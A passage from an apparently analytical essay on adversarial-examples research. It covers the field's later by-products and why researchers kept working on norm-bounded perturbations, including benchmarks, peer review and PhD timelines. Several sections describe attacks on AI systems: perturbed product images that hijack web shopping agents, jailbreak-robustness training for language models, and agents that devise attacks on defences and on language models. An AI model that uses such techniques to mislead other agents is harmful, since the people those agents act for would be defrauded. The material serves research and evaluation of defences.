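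In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods produce one perturbation at a time, often aimed at a fixed harmful answer, while real jailbreaks lead to many kinds of output, including role-play, computer code and replies in other languages. Their method computes several perturbations of equal length and favours sets that push the activations in the model's later layers in different directions. They then train the model to refuse under all of them. So researchers who work on this kind of training are now asking whether their perturbations resemble real failures, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked about images.

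Casper and colleagues also found some support for the critics in image classification. They tested ImageNet classifiers on 18 kinds of attack held out of training. After training against norm-bounded changes to the image, most versions of the network were more vulnerable to these attacks. Perturbing a hidden layer instead gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### The practice of adaptive evaluation

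Researchers knew before the critique that they should test each defence with attacks designed for it. The more useful lesson, that people who know this principle still test their own defences badly, came later, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020.

The practice has since spread to other problems. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents devise attacks on language models, argues that a defence must survive such attacks for a claim of robustness to be credible. The practice is probably the best example of a gain that depended on work after 2018. It required enough people to publish defences with precise claims that others could refute, even if few of the defences were good.

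### Cloaking artists' images

Gilmer and colleagues had found no attacker who strictly needed an invisible change, but artists protecting their style have a better reason to keep changes small. Someone can train an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and produce new ones in the same style. Tools such as Glaze and Mist add a small perturbation to each picture before the artist publishes it, in the hope that a generator trained on the pictures will learn the wrong style. The perturbation has to be small because visitors to the artist's website should still see the picture more or less as the artist made it.

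By 2024, people had downloaded such tools more than a million times. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three of them in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. For ten artists, they compared imitations based on protected pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones. Five people judged each pair. If they chose the imitation from protected pictures half the time, the protection had made no difference, and if they never chose it, the protection had worked completely.

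The most effective simple method of bypassing the protections had a median score above 40% for every tool. With Glaze, the score was 30% even without any attempt to bypass it, although its developers' evaluation implied at most 10%. Protection varied considerably between artists, and artists cannot check how much they are getting.

The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. Professional artists might have noticed differences that the workers missed. But if ordinary customers can't tell imitations from an artist's own work, the artist may still lose business.

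In the standard problem, the attacker sees the finished model and then chooses a perturbation. An artist using a tool like Glaze must choose the perturbation first, and the imitator can respond with any method that exists now or later. Glaze's developers released a version aimed at the methods in the study, but an update can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues had noticed the same disadvantage in earlier research on defences, and they ask developers of these tools to adopt adaptive evaluation too.

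Research on norm-bounded adversarial examples supplied both the idea behind a widely used product and the methods that showed the product was unreliable. The idea dates to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. The testing methods owe more to later papers, mainly those that broke defences.

### Perturbed images that mislead agents

An AI agent that shops or books travel for someone often works from pictures of webpages, and other people supply many of the images on those pages. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could achieve by controlling one image, such as a product photograph. Over 2,250 tasks, their attack made agents take the attacker's chosen action 91.9% of the time on average, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. An April 2026 review, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats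 and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a page's pixels misled agents 67% of the time. Letting an agent reflect or explore more options sometimes made it easier to mislead.

Altering a product photo to fool an AI shopping agent is closer to the standard norm-bounded problem than altering a stop sign or malware is. A seller who does this probably also wants human shoppers to see a normal photo, and the website's moderators might notice a strange one. The seller can also set the exact pixel values.

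Han and colleagues gave themselves full access to the agent's code and model while they prepared the images. That is realistic for open-source agents, and the images also worked on some models they hadn't used in preparation. But attackers who can add text to a page may simply write instructions for the agent, so the critics' point about easier methods still applies. The researchers' tests also don't show that any criminal has used such images.

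The attack may not have needed a decade of work on image classifiers, since its basic technique is old. Earlier attacks lacked an account of how an agent gets from a page to an action, which researchers working on CIFAR-10 had no reason to study. The case for the later papers would be stronger if they had produced a defence that carried over to agents. Han and colleagues found that three existing defences for agents had little effect, and that defences adapted to their attack worked only when they also made the agent much worse at ordinary tasks.

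### Gradients, transfer learning and randomised smoothing

Adversarial training had side effects that interested people who weren't concerned with attacks. The gradient of a classifier's loss shows which pixels affect its answer most. In an ordinary network, a picture of this gradient looks like noise. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that in adversarially trained networks it follows edges and other features that people recognise. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) found that the gradients were also meaningful by quantitative measures, although networks with more interpretable gradients tended to be less accurate. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found interpretable gradients even after training with a small perturbation budget, which left accuracy close to that of an ordinary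 network.

These results are easy to overstate. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of what robustness research had taught about deep learning, cautions that claims about agreement with human vision rest mostly on visualisations. Also, the first of these results appeared in May 2018, two months before the critique.

A more practical benefit is in transfer learning, in which developers take a network trained on one dataset and adapt it to another task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 classification tasks, and on finding and outlining objects in pictures. The robust networks consistently did as well or better, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. This favours adversarial training, because the loss of clean accuracy on the original dataset doesn't always carry over to other tasks. *Adversarially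 robust transfer learning* (2019) found that developers could also transfer some robustness. This was three times faster than adversarial training on the new task, but the resulting networks were less robust.

Both transfer results came after the critique. To get them, researchers had to try robust networks on new tasks rather than design another defence for the original task.

Randomised smoothing depends more clearly on continued work on defences. If a share p of noisy copies of an image get the winning label, and σ is the strength of the noise, the label can't change within an l2 distance of

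$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 84% certifies a distance of about 0.5, and a vote of 99% certifies about 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the method can be applied to very large networks. When Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset.

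This result came in February 2019, seven months after the critique, and its guarantees were tighter than those others had proved shortly before. It might have taken much longer if everyone had stopped in 2018. However, it is mainly progress on the original problem. The extensions in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) certify regions of other shapes, but they still cover only limited changes to an input.

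### Old defences as a test for AI agents

*AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is the one by-product that needed many papers. An AI agent is given the code of a published defence and must produce images that break it. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. This is an unusually good test because researchers really do this work and a computer can score the result without human help.

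By the time of the conference, a combination of the best agents could break 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones written for teaching. On its own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. The two were almost level on the teaching versions, at 79% and 75%, so a test that used only those versions would have missed most of the difference between the models.

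An earlier version of the paper shows where agents failed. Of 51 implementations, the best agent got 31 running in a usable form and could compute gradients through 22. A single gradient step worked on 13 and the full iterated attack on 11, so most failures happened before the agent started an attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library.

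No one seems to have published a score for the much stronger models of late 2026, so the 37% figure is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The closest newer result is from *Claudini* in March 2026. Its agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the attacks also worked on other models and tasks.

Even this benchmark doesn't justify all the papers it came from. Carlini and colleagues left out most variants of adversarial training, because dozens of them differ only in ways that don't matter to an attacker. They could also run the code of only 46 of the 211 papers they selected. If all of that code had still worked, about a fifth as many papers would have been enough for a benchmark of the same size.

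### What would show that less work was not enough

Nearly all the tools and findings that other fields have borrowed from this research date from 2013 to 2020, so the years in which the field was largest have contributed little so far. Defenders can reasonably reply that nobody knew in 2018 which papers would turn out to be useful, and that a field has to produce many to get a few good ones. But if that were the whole explanation, useful results should have kept appearing as the papers accumulated. This evidence isn't conclusive, because recent papers have had less time to influence other fields.

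Researchers could use latent adversarial training to test whether the later CIFAR-10 papers contributed anything beyond the 2017 method. They could apply the better losses and training procedures from those papers to a language model's activations and compare the result with the 2017 method, using the same model and the same amount of computation. The later papers would deserve part of the credit if their procedures made the model much harder to jailbreak, but not if the 2017 method did just as well.

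There is some evidence that a more realistic problem could have produced the same tools, since Biggio and colleagues devised their gradient attack for malicious PDF files before the standard problem existed. But attacks on malware are harder to score, because somebody has to check that the altered file still works. The case for the standard problem would be weak if researchers on malware or spam had learned to evaluate defences properly just as early and with far fewer papers, and much stronger if they learned it only by copying the image researchers.

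The best evidence that papers published after 2018 helped with other problems would be a defence that depends on one of their results and protects web agents from perturbed images, with drawbacks the agents' developers will accept.

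## How benchmarks, peer review and PhD timelines affect the choice of problem

Most of what other fields have borrowed from research on small perturbations dates from 2020 or earlier, but researchers were still publishing on the standard problem in October 2026. Perhaps they continued because such papers help their careers. Researchers need publications and students need theses, and both are easier to get from a familiar problem with a public ranking. Studies of science in general support parts of this explanation, but hardly any of them cover adversarial examples, so they are better evidence of how these pressures work than of how much the pressures mattered in this case.

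### How a shared score makes small gains publishable

A benchmark is a fixed task with a dataset and a measure of success, which lets anyone compare methods. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces its role in AI to the 1980s, when DARPA wanted to know what its grants were producing. In 1985 a programme manager proposed a speech recognition contest, in which the grant would go to the team whose system transcribed the most words correctly on recordings it had never processed before. Linguists had derided statistical models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled the dispute. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model slightly outscored a system of hand-written rules, and a year later it won easily.

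Koch and Peterson base their history on 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues. They argue that benchmarks changed which career choices are safe. If a paper is judged important for beating the best previous score, the safest plan is to alter the current best method slightly. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation might bring smaller and smaller improvements, but "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

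The norm-bounded problem suits a PhD timeline well. A student can download a defended network from RobustBench, change the training loss, run AutoAttack and compare the result with published scores. Nobody has to label images by hand or ask a company for its records. To study how uploaders get pirated boxing matches past a filter, the student would have to obtain streams and a filter, decide what counts as a watchable video, pay people to judge it, and convince reviewers that the setup is fair. If the filter turned out to be trivial to evade, the student might not get a paper out of the work.

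Some of the publishable gains are too small to mean much. Suppose two defences disagree about 10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with one right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{10{,}000}}\approx 0.0032$$

or 0.32 percentage points. A lead of less than about 0.6 points could therefore depend on which images happen to be in the test set. Training the same network again from a different random start adds further variation. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that such variation can swamp the gains that papers report, and argues that the field should judge work by its ideas instead.

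Concentration on a few datasets is common throughout machine learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, using a public catalogue that linked papers to their datasets. For each task, they computed the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality more familiar from income statistics. If researchers on a task use n datasets, and dataset i is used x_i times, the coefficient is

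$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar x}$$

where x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied this by n/(n−1) to correct for small numbers of datasets. The result is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, a task with four datasets, used 60, 25, 10 and 5 times, scores 0.60. That was the median for a task in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

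Koch and colleagues also found that in the median computer-vision task, 71.9% of papers used datasets made for another task, compared with 27.4% in language processing. Robustness research fits this pattern. MNIST was made to test digit reading, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test object recognition, so none of them specified an attacker or an attacker's costs. Koch and colleagues don't treat borrowing datasets or concentrating on a few as bad in itself. A shared dataset makes results comparable, and few institutions can afford to build a large one.

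Ordinary benchmarks eventually stop being useful. Koch and colleagues mention Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures that researchers introduced because MNIST had come to seem over-used and too easy. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still hard, since the best defence fails on about a quarter of the images under attack. A student who starts now can still hope to lower that failure rate, and whenever somebody breaks a promising defence, the rate to beat returns to what it was before.

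### Why benchmarks don't explain everything

The same benchmark culture also produced a rapid change of direction. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet with an error rate more than 10% below those of its competitors. In Koch and Peterson's data, publications on deep learning rise sharply from 2013, while research on the main alternatives stays roughly level. They point out that staying level in a field growing this quickly means having a shrinking share of it.

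This suggests that benchmarks help researchers change methods quickly but do little to make them change problems. AlexNet's designers could prove their point on a test that their rivals already accepted. Gilmer and colleagues had no such test, because no score on CIFAR-10 can show that CIFAR-10 is the wrong test. They had to persuade people with scenarios, and anyone who agreed then had to build a new test before publishing anything. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* makes much the same case as Koch and Peterson, concluding that benchmarking allowed very fast progress but discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives.

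In 2018 a researcher could reasonably have expected the robustness benchmark to work, because benchmarks had a good enough record. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Machine-learning researchers put test data online and competed over it for years, even though statisticians would have locked it away, and the field still advanced.

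Benchmarks may become harder to do without as a field grows. The language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered conferences where everybody knew each other and judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done it before. Benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as their field expanded. Some interviewees thought benchmarks had become necessary because people could no longer follow progress through personal contacts. Research on adversarial examples expanded similarly in only a few years.

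Timing also limits how much RobustBench's public ranking can explain, because the number of papers on attacking computer vision had been rising sharply since 2017 and RobustBench didn't exist until 2020. In most recent papers, researchers aren't aiming for first place either. They test a new component against an older network of the same design, which takes much less compute than training a record-breaking model. So if benchmarks kept the work going, it was probably more because they let researchers make comparisons with little compute than because researchers were competing for first place.

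### What reviewers accept

After helping Tramèr and others break thirteen defences, Carlini wrote *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), in which he blamed some of the field's trouble on how conferences choose papers. The three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had each recently received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences, and too few reviewers knew how to check one.

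Suppose two out of three reviewers lack that knowledge, and each paper goes to three reviewers at random. The chance that none of the three can check the defence properly is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\approx 0.30$$

If each submission had three reviewers, chosen independently, and each reviewer had a two-thirds chance of not being an expert, about 22 of 75 submissions would get no expert reviewer. The two-thirds figure is hypothetical, but the example shows how a few broken defences could be accepted every year even if every reviewer did their best.

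Carlini also thought researchers had little reason to test their own defences hard. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which he said nobody would publish. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberately running weak tests. Good attacks take time, and people find it hard to spend that time when nobody requires it and the best outcome is a negative result.

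His complaint about the scope of claims is more directly relevant to the choice of problem. As far as he could tell, reviewers wanted defences that worked in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that made narrower claims and had never been accepted at a conference. Anyone who followed Gilmer and colleagues' advice would write that kind of paper. For instance, a defence for an upload filter might assume that an attacker gets ten attempts before losing the account, and a reviewer could ask what happens if the attacker opens another. The standard problem has narrow rules too, but reviewers have seen them so often that few are likely to ask for a justification.

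The last step is an inference, because Carlini doesn't report that reviewers demanded norm-bounded tests. His post gives one very experienced researcher's impressions, without a count of reviews. He also wrote that he believed in the research direction, and that he would prefer modest papers done well to "groundbreaking" ones that were clearly wrong.

A year later, in the slides for *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini distinguished research that identifies new problems from research that solves known ones, and urged colleagues to work on real systems. He judged attacks by whether they had new ideas, a real target and a realistic threat model, and an attack on ad blockers met all three criteria. He also listed what would be new about attacking a content filter. The attacker gets few queries and doesn't know the network's design or how the system processes an image before the network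 sees it. These constraints raise good research questions, but they also make a paper riskier, because outsiders can't easily reproduce the experiment and the company may change the filter before the reviews arrive.

Zhang argues that reviewers hold defences to a stricter standard than attacks. A defence has to survive every attack tried against it, while an attack paper only has to show one failure. The works cited in Zhang's 16 reviews support this. Among the works cited, attack papers outnumber defence papers by between about 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 at security conferences, and by between 4.6 to 1 and 17 to 1 at the three main computer-vision conferences.

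However, the pattern doesn't hold at the conferences Carlini was describing. For every 100 defence papers, Zhang found 82 attack papers at NeurIPS, 84 at ICML and 95 at ICLR. Reviewers there did accept defences, many of which later turned out not to work. The figures cover all of AI security and privacy, so they don't isolate norm-bounded defences. Zhang also infers incentives from the papers that reviews cite, and rejected papers would be better evidence of what reviewers refuse.

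These conferences haven't been slow to accept new subjects, which suggests that their reviewers don't mainly favour familiar settings. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) compared the keywords in abstracts from 2013 to 2022 and found that ICML and NeurIPS, both founded in the 1980s, grew steadily more like ICLR, which began in 2013 as a conference for deep learning. The paper also cites studies in which journal reviewers favoured novel manuscripts but grant panels marked novel proposals down. If the same is true of robustness research, funders may have done more than reviewers to keep researchers working on norm-bounded examples. An academic with a three-year grant for adversarial training also has to spend it on something close to that subject.

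### Whether caution pays

Continuing with an old subject may be safer even if reviewers are open to new ones. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied this choice in biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, using about 6.5 million abstracts. They treated two chemicals as linked if the same article mentioned both. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in new articles repeated links already in the literature, 12.4% joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares barely changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known ones.

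Novelty paid off when it worked. Articles with only known links received 8.38 citations on average, articles with a new link 11.00, and articles with a new chemical 12.90. But some projects never lead to an article, so a researcher who wants citations has to multiply these averages by the chance of success. A new link is the better bet only if

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{repeat}}}>\frac{8.38}{11.00}\approx 0.76$$

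where p is the chance that the project ends in a publication. For a new chemical the threshold is 0.65. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, and conclude that the cautious choice usually brings more citations. They couldn't check, because failed projects leave no articles behind. They also found that prizewinners took risks more often than other scientists, so people who gamble may be hoping for recognition that ordinary citation counts don't capture.

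The same calculation can be done for robustness research, using an invented 50% chance of acceptance for a norm-bounded paper. If the biomedical ratio holds, a project on a real filter would need at least a 38% chance to be worth trying. That chance seems optimistic for a project that depends on a company's cooperation, paid human judges and reviewers who have never seen the setup. But nobody has measured these chances, and novelty may increase citations much more or much less in machine learning than in chemistry.

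Young researchers have the most to lose from a failed project. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* describes the later published version of the study. It gives the example of a young researcher who prefers incremental experiments because they need to publish often. James Evans, one of the study's three researchers, suggested rewarding whole groups, or funding people independently of their projects so that they can spread the risk over several projects.

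Bao and colleagues studied what happened to researchers who stuck with their subject when their field changed. They identified 5,359 people who published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022. For each year a person published, a language model scored how similar the new papers were to that person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

From 2013 onward, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work published more but were cited less. A ten-point increase in similarity to earlier work was associated with about 0.3 more papers that year and an average citation rank about two percentile points lower. Before 2013, similarity showed no clear relationship with citation rank. Researchers who had been most successful, or who worked in established teams, changed direction more slowly.

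These effects are fairly small and correlational. The model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation rank, although Bao and colleagues got similar results with several other methods. Still, the results may help explain how a field can go on producing papers after its influence has started to fall. If a university counts papers, a researcher may be better off staying in a field for years after someone seeking citations would have left. The comparison is limited because deep learning gave people a demonstrably better method to move to, whereas anyone leaving the standard problem in 2018 had much less evidence about what to work on instead.

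Large changes of research interest are uncommon. *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes a study of physicists' publications, which found that the bigger the change over a career, the fewer scientists had made it. For a robustness researcher, moving from small perturbations to phishing is a bigger change than moving to image rotations, because it requires learning how criminals work and how browsers display pages.

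### How long PhD students could keep a topic alive

A student who started a thesis on adversarial training in September 2017 had good reason to finish it, whatever they thought of the critique published ten months later. Changing topic could have set them back a year or more, and the thesis could still be good work. Reasons like these must have kept some people on the problem, and a simple model can be used to estimate roughly how long this effect could last.

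Imagine 100 students who each spend five years on the problem, with 20 finishing and 20 starting every year. Suppose the critique persuades every newcomer to choose something else but doesn't affect anyone who has already started. After t years, the number of students left is

$$N(t)=100\left(1-\frac{t}{5}\right)$$

which reaches zero in mid-2023. With seven-year PhDs and another year before the last papers appear, the end would come in mid-2026, but by then only a few stragglers would be publishing. The model is only an illustration, and real students don't all start at once or take equally long. But it does show that an active literature in 2026 needs people who chose the topic after the critique. PhD timelines alone can't explain why they did.

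A critique could also persuade many newcomers without anyone being able to tell from the number of papers. The next table adds two cases in which newcomers become half as likely to choose the topic. The number of students entering the wider field stays the same in one case and grows by 20% a year in the other.

| Years after the critique | No newcomer chooses the topic | Half as many choose it, field stays the same size | Newcomers half as likely to choose it, field's intake grows 20% a year |
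|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 86 |
| 3 | 40 | 70 | 84 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 84 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 89 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 | 107 |

In the last case, the number of students dips slightly but is above its starting point after six years, even though the topic has lost half its appeal. Someone who counted papers would probably conclude that the critique had failed.

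PhD timelines may help to explain why the number of computer-vision papers at leading venues kept rising until 2021. Students often publish more towards the end of a PhD than at the beginning. If many students started in 2017 and 2018, when the subject was fashionable, many of their papers would have come out between 2020 and 2022. The peak would then reflect choices that students made before the critique appeared or soon afterwards. This is a guess, but it fits the dates better than the release of ChatGPT does.

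Supervisors also influence which problems newcomers choose. A supervisor who already has the code, grant and expertise for adversarial training may well suggest it to each new student over a career of several decades. In that case, the length of a PhD has little effect on how long the topic lasts, because work on it continues until supervisors change their minds. Bao and colleagues' finding about established teams is consistent with this. However, they also cite plate tectonics, which senior geologists accepted sooner than their younger colleagues did. Senior researchers have less to lose from a failed project, and some use that freedom to take up new ideas.

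There is little direct evidence on how students choose problems. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* compared the most productive tenth of scientists with everybody else. During the first 12 years of a career, the most productive switched topics less often than average, but after that they switched more often. A student who knows this might decide to keep the same topic until they have a permanent job. But the study gives another possible reason for the early pattern, which is that people may switch because their topic is too hard or too dull to produce results. If so, students who can get papers out of CIFAR-10 would have no reason to switch.

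The students in these studies worked on many subjects. Nobody seems to have asked students of adversarial machine learning why they chose the standard problem, what their supervisors suggested, or whether they had heard of the critique before they started.

### Explanations that don't depend on careers

Researchers could also have continued for reasons that have little to do with publications or theses. Five of these explanations lead to different predictions.

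| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The defenders are right about the problem's scientific value | Well-informed researchers stay, and later results keep proving useful elsewhere |
| The whole field grew | The number of norm-bounded papers holds up while their share falls |
| Academics lack the computing power for large models | Researchers with access to a company's computers leave first |
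| There is no agreed replacement | People who leave scatter over many problems, then gather quickly once one of them has an accepted score |
| Companies don't share data on attacks | Realistic work comes mostly from people with contacts in companies or from areas with public data |

Carlini's support for the research in 2020 is some evidence for the first explanation, since he knew the critique well and had seen more failed defences than almost anyone. Leo Schwinn and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that robustness research aims mainly at long-term insight and less at protecting real systems immediately. The explanation is weakest in its prediction about later results, since most of the useful ones came early.

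Machine learning grew enormously in these years, which is almost certainly part of why research on norm-bounded examples continued. That growth doesn't explain why newcomers chose this problem over others, and its effect can't be tested properly without a yearly count of norm-bounded papers, which is missing.

Limited computing power could reasonably explain why academics kept working on norm-bounded examples after 2022. According to Schwinn and colleagues, robustness researchers traditionally used small models and datasets because the problem was so hard, but even the smallest language models in robustness benchmarks have more than seven billion parameters. One of Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks has about a ninetieth as many. A university group might be able to train that network but not a language model that size. Computing power can't explain why researchers stayed with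 the problem in 2018, because the tests on rotated or otherwise altered images that Gilmer and colleagues proposed that year needed no more of it than norm-bounded attacks do.

People moved to language models in large numbers although the new field had no agreed limit on the attacker and no standard way to score success. This also suggests that researchers were not waiting for an agreed replacement. The field dealt with products that millions of people were using, and anyone could start by typing a prompt. The lack of a replacement probably mattered more to those who wanted to continue with image classifiers.

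Companies keep most of their evidence private. Apruzzese and colleagues, for example, needed a security company's records for their phishing study. Zhang notes that a company has good reasons to keep its protections secret, while an academic who finds a weakness can publish it. Schwinn and colleagues add that academics know too little about companies' safety systems to design realistic substitutes. But researchers could still find material on real evasion for at least some kinds of crime. Ji and colleagues built their large collection of phishing pages from reported addresses.

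Several of these explanations could be true at once and reinforce one another. For example, a fast-growing field brings in students who need a thesis topic. If they have little computing power and no company data, a small public benchmark is one of the few things they can work on.

### Whether anyone had been shown to be wrong

Calling this persistence inertia assumes that researchers had a decisive reason to stop. The AlexNet result came close to being one for people then working on other ways to recognise images, because they could run the network themselves and see that it beat their own methods on a test they had chosen. The relevance critique, by contrast, was an argument about purposes, and it left room to continue because it exempted work that aimed to understand machine learning.

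A researcher could therefore accept nearly all of the critique and change only the introduction of the next paper. That would have been the right response for someone whose motive had always been scientific, but also the easiest one for someone who wanted to keep publishing and didn't much care about the justification. Both would write similar introductions, so the reasons researchers give in their papers aren't very good evidence of why they continued.

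Researchers' experiments can indicate why they chose the problem. Someone who wants to understand how networks differ from people has reason to ask why a defence works and to test it on fog, rotations and other changes outside the norm bound. A researcher who mainly needs another paper can stop after reporting higher robust accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled images is an example of the first kind of work. Adding a component to an old network to gain a point of robust accuracy, without explaining the gain, is probably an example of the second, although it may have taught the component's designers something.

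The strongest evidence of inertia would be researchers who still give security as the reason for their work but name no attacker. Khan and colleagues came close in 2026, although they also wanted to build interpretable models. Shirian and colleagues gave a different reason for using the norm. Two papers are too few to show which is typical, but it would be easy to check many more. If the critique had any effect, the share of norm-bounded papers that claim a security purpose should have fallen after 2018, even if the number of papers didn't.

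### Data that would separate the explanations

Total numbers of papers can't distinguish these explanations, because several of them predict the same totals. It would help to follow individual researchers. If N_t people are working on the standard problem in year t, then

$$N_{t+1}=N_t+E_t-L_t$$

where E_t is the number who start working on it and L_t the number who leave. A stable total might mean that the same people stayed for eight years. It might equally mean that most of them left and newcomers replaced them. The first would point to habit, sunk costs or real conviction, and the second to whatever draws people in, such as supervisors or cheap benchmarks.

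Finding out would require sorting papers by threat model and recording the norm, the budget, the stated purpose and whether the paper cites the critique. The defence papers collected for *AutoAdvExBench* would be a good place to start. Bao and colleagues' similarity score wouldn't be enough by itself, because it measures how much a person's new papers differ from their old ones. It would reflect a move from one dataset to another without showing whether the person had stopped using the norm bound.

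Their statistical model could be adapted, however. For person i in year t, let s be the share of their papers that deal with the standard problem:

$$s_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta_1\,\text{finished}_{i,t}+\beta_2\,\text{compute}_{i,t}+\beta_3\,\text{company}_{i,t}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

α_i stands for everything constant about the person, and γ_t for everything that affects everybody in a given year, such as the release of ChatGPT. The next terms indicate whether the person has finished their PhD, has access to a lot of computing power, and has a partner in a company. ε is what remains unexplained. If PhD timelines kept people on the problem, β₁ should be clearly negative, because people would leave soon after graduating. If a lack of computing power or data kept them there, β₂ or β₃ should be negative.

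This model can't separate the effect of the critique from everything else in γ_t, because the critique reached everyone in the same year. Comparing students who started in September 2017 with those who started in September 2018 would be more useful. If the critique influenced newcomers, the second group should have chosen the standard problem less often, after allowing for the growth of the field. Thesis records usually name the supervisor, so the same data would also show whether students chose the problem mainly when their supervisors already worked on it.

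Reviews could be studied more directly because ICLR publishes its own, including many for papers it rejected. Researchers could count how often reviewers asked for AutoAttack or CIFAR-10 results, and compare the scores that the same people received for norm-bounded papers and for papers with more realistic attackers. Using the same people would help separate the effect of the topic from that of ability. The reviews would not cover projects that people never started because they expected a bad review, so researchers would also have to interview people about what they had considered and dropped.

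It is hard to track whether researchers left the standard problem for other subjects, because papers must be matched to the right people. Bao and colleagues matched papers to people by name, email address and employer, and a check of 100 authors found 96% of the matches correct. They warn that common Chinese names make matching harder, and that Chinese scientists were less represented at these conferences in the years they sampled. If papers by two people with the same name were attributed to one person, that person could wrongly appear to have changed subjects.
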